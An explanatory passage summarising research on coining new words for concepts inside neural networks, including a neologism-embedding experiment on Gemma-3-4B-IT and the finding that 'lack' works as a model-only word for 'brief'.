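*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for the concepts that networks use. The paper accepts that prose may be able to describe any concept, but notes that describing a house each time would be cumbersome compared with saying "house". A word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

If a definition has D characters and the new word that replaces it has w, using the concept n times takes D + n·w characters instead of n·D. With a 139-character definition and an 8-character word, a hundred uses take 939 characters instead of 13,900. The word saves nothing if the concept appears only once. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim therefore want words for concepts that are general enough to be useful often but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would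 rarely be used, and a word like "thing" conveys little.

People also have to be able to learn the concept. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player. Researchers found concepts in it that were new to chess and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters could learn these concepts because they were already close to understanding them, but most people would not have been.

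Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words on the small language model Gemma-3-4B-IT. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They used 2,100 training examples, each pairing a request that ended with "Give me a [new word] answer" with a reply that had a certain property, such as being a single sentence or flattering the user. They then asked the model to describe the word, replaced the word with its description, and measured how much of the word's effect remained.

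On a scale where 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples, the new words averaged 92% over seven properties, the model's long prose descriptions 83%, and the best single English synonyms 39%. The new words' lead over the descriptions comes from one property, using the word "like" very often, where the new word scored 103% and the description 32%. Over the other six, the descriptions averaged 92% and the new words 90%. For most of these properties, the new word made the request shorter but not more effective.

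New words can make either format shorter. Prose can combine them with ordinary grammar, while a program can name a new function and define it exactly. But a word that works for a model may be useless to people. A new word's embedding is a long list of numbers that only the model can use directly, and even a familiar word can have a meaning that only models share. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" is a compact explanation that works for both models, but hardly any human reader would guess that it means "brief".
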